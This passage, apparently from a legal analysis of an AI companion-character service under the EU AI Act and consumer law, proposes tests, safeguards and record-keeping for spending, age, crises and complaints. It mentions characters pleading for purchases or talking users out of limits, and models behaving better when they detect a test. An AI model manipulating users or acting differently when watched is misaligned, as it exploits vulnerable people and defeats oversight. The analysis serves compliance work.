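| **Spending** | Check whether purchases rise after emotional messages | A monthly limit that users set in advance; no requests for gifts | Each purchase, with the messages just before it |
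| **Age** | Estimate how many "adults" mention school or ask a parent's permission | An age check that does not collect identity documents; a second check when a user seems to be a child | Warning signs and the company's response |
| **Delusions and crises** | Simulate weeks of conversation with manic, psychotic and suicidal users | No agreement with delusions or encouragement to stop medicine; referrals to help | Failure rates for each model version |
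| **Complaints** | Submit a trial complaint and see who receives it | A named person with the power to switch a feature off | The complaint, the investigation and the outcome |

The company could have done most of this testing before launch without breaching Article 5. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, even when developers experiment with manipulative techniques. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. The company tested its pleas on paying subscribers, so the test itself could count as prohibited use if Article 5's other conditions were met.

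Besides testing before launch, the company should check a sample of real conversations afterward, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. The European Commission lists a system that does this among its examples of deceptive techniques. The company should remove names from the sample and let only a few staff read it.

The characters must not talk users into undoing the changes. If Tom sets a spending limit and his character begs him to raise it, the limit does little to protect him. According to Sibony and colleagues, the Digital Fairness Act proposal would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its digital fairness rules. A character that talked users out of switching off an addictive feature would be an obvious candidate for this ban.

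Product liability claims can arrive many years after launch, but data protection law does not let a company store every intimate conversation that long just in case. The company can keep old models, character instructions and simulated test results for as long as claims are possible, because these records need not contain users' personal data. It should delete real conversations sooner, let users download their own logs, and stop automatic deletion for an account as soon as someone reports an injury.
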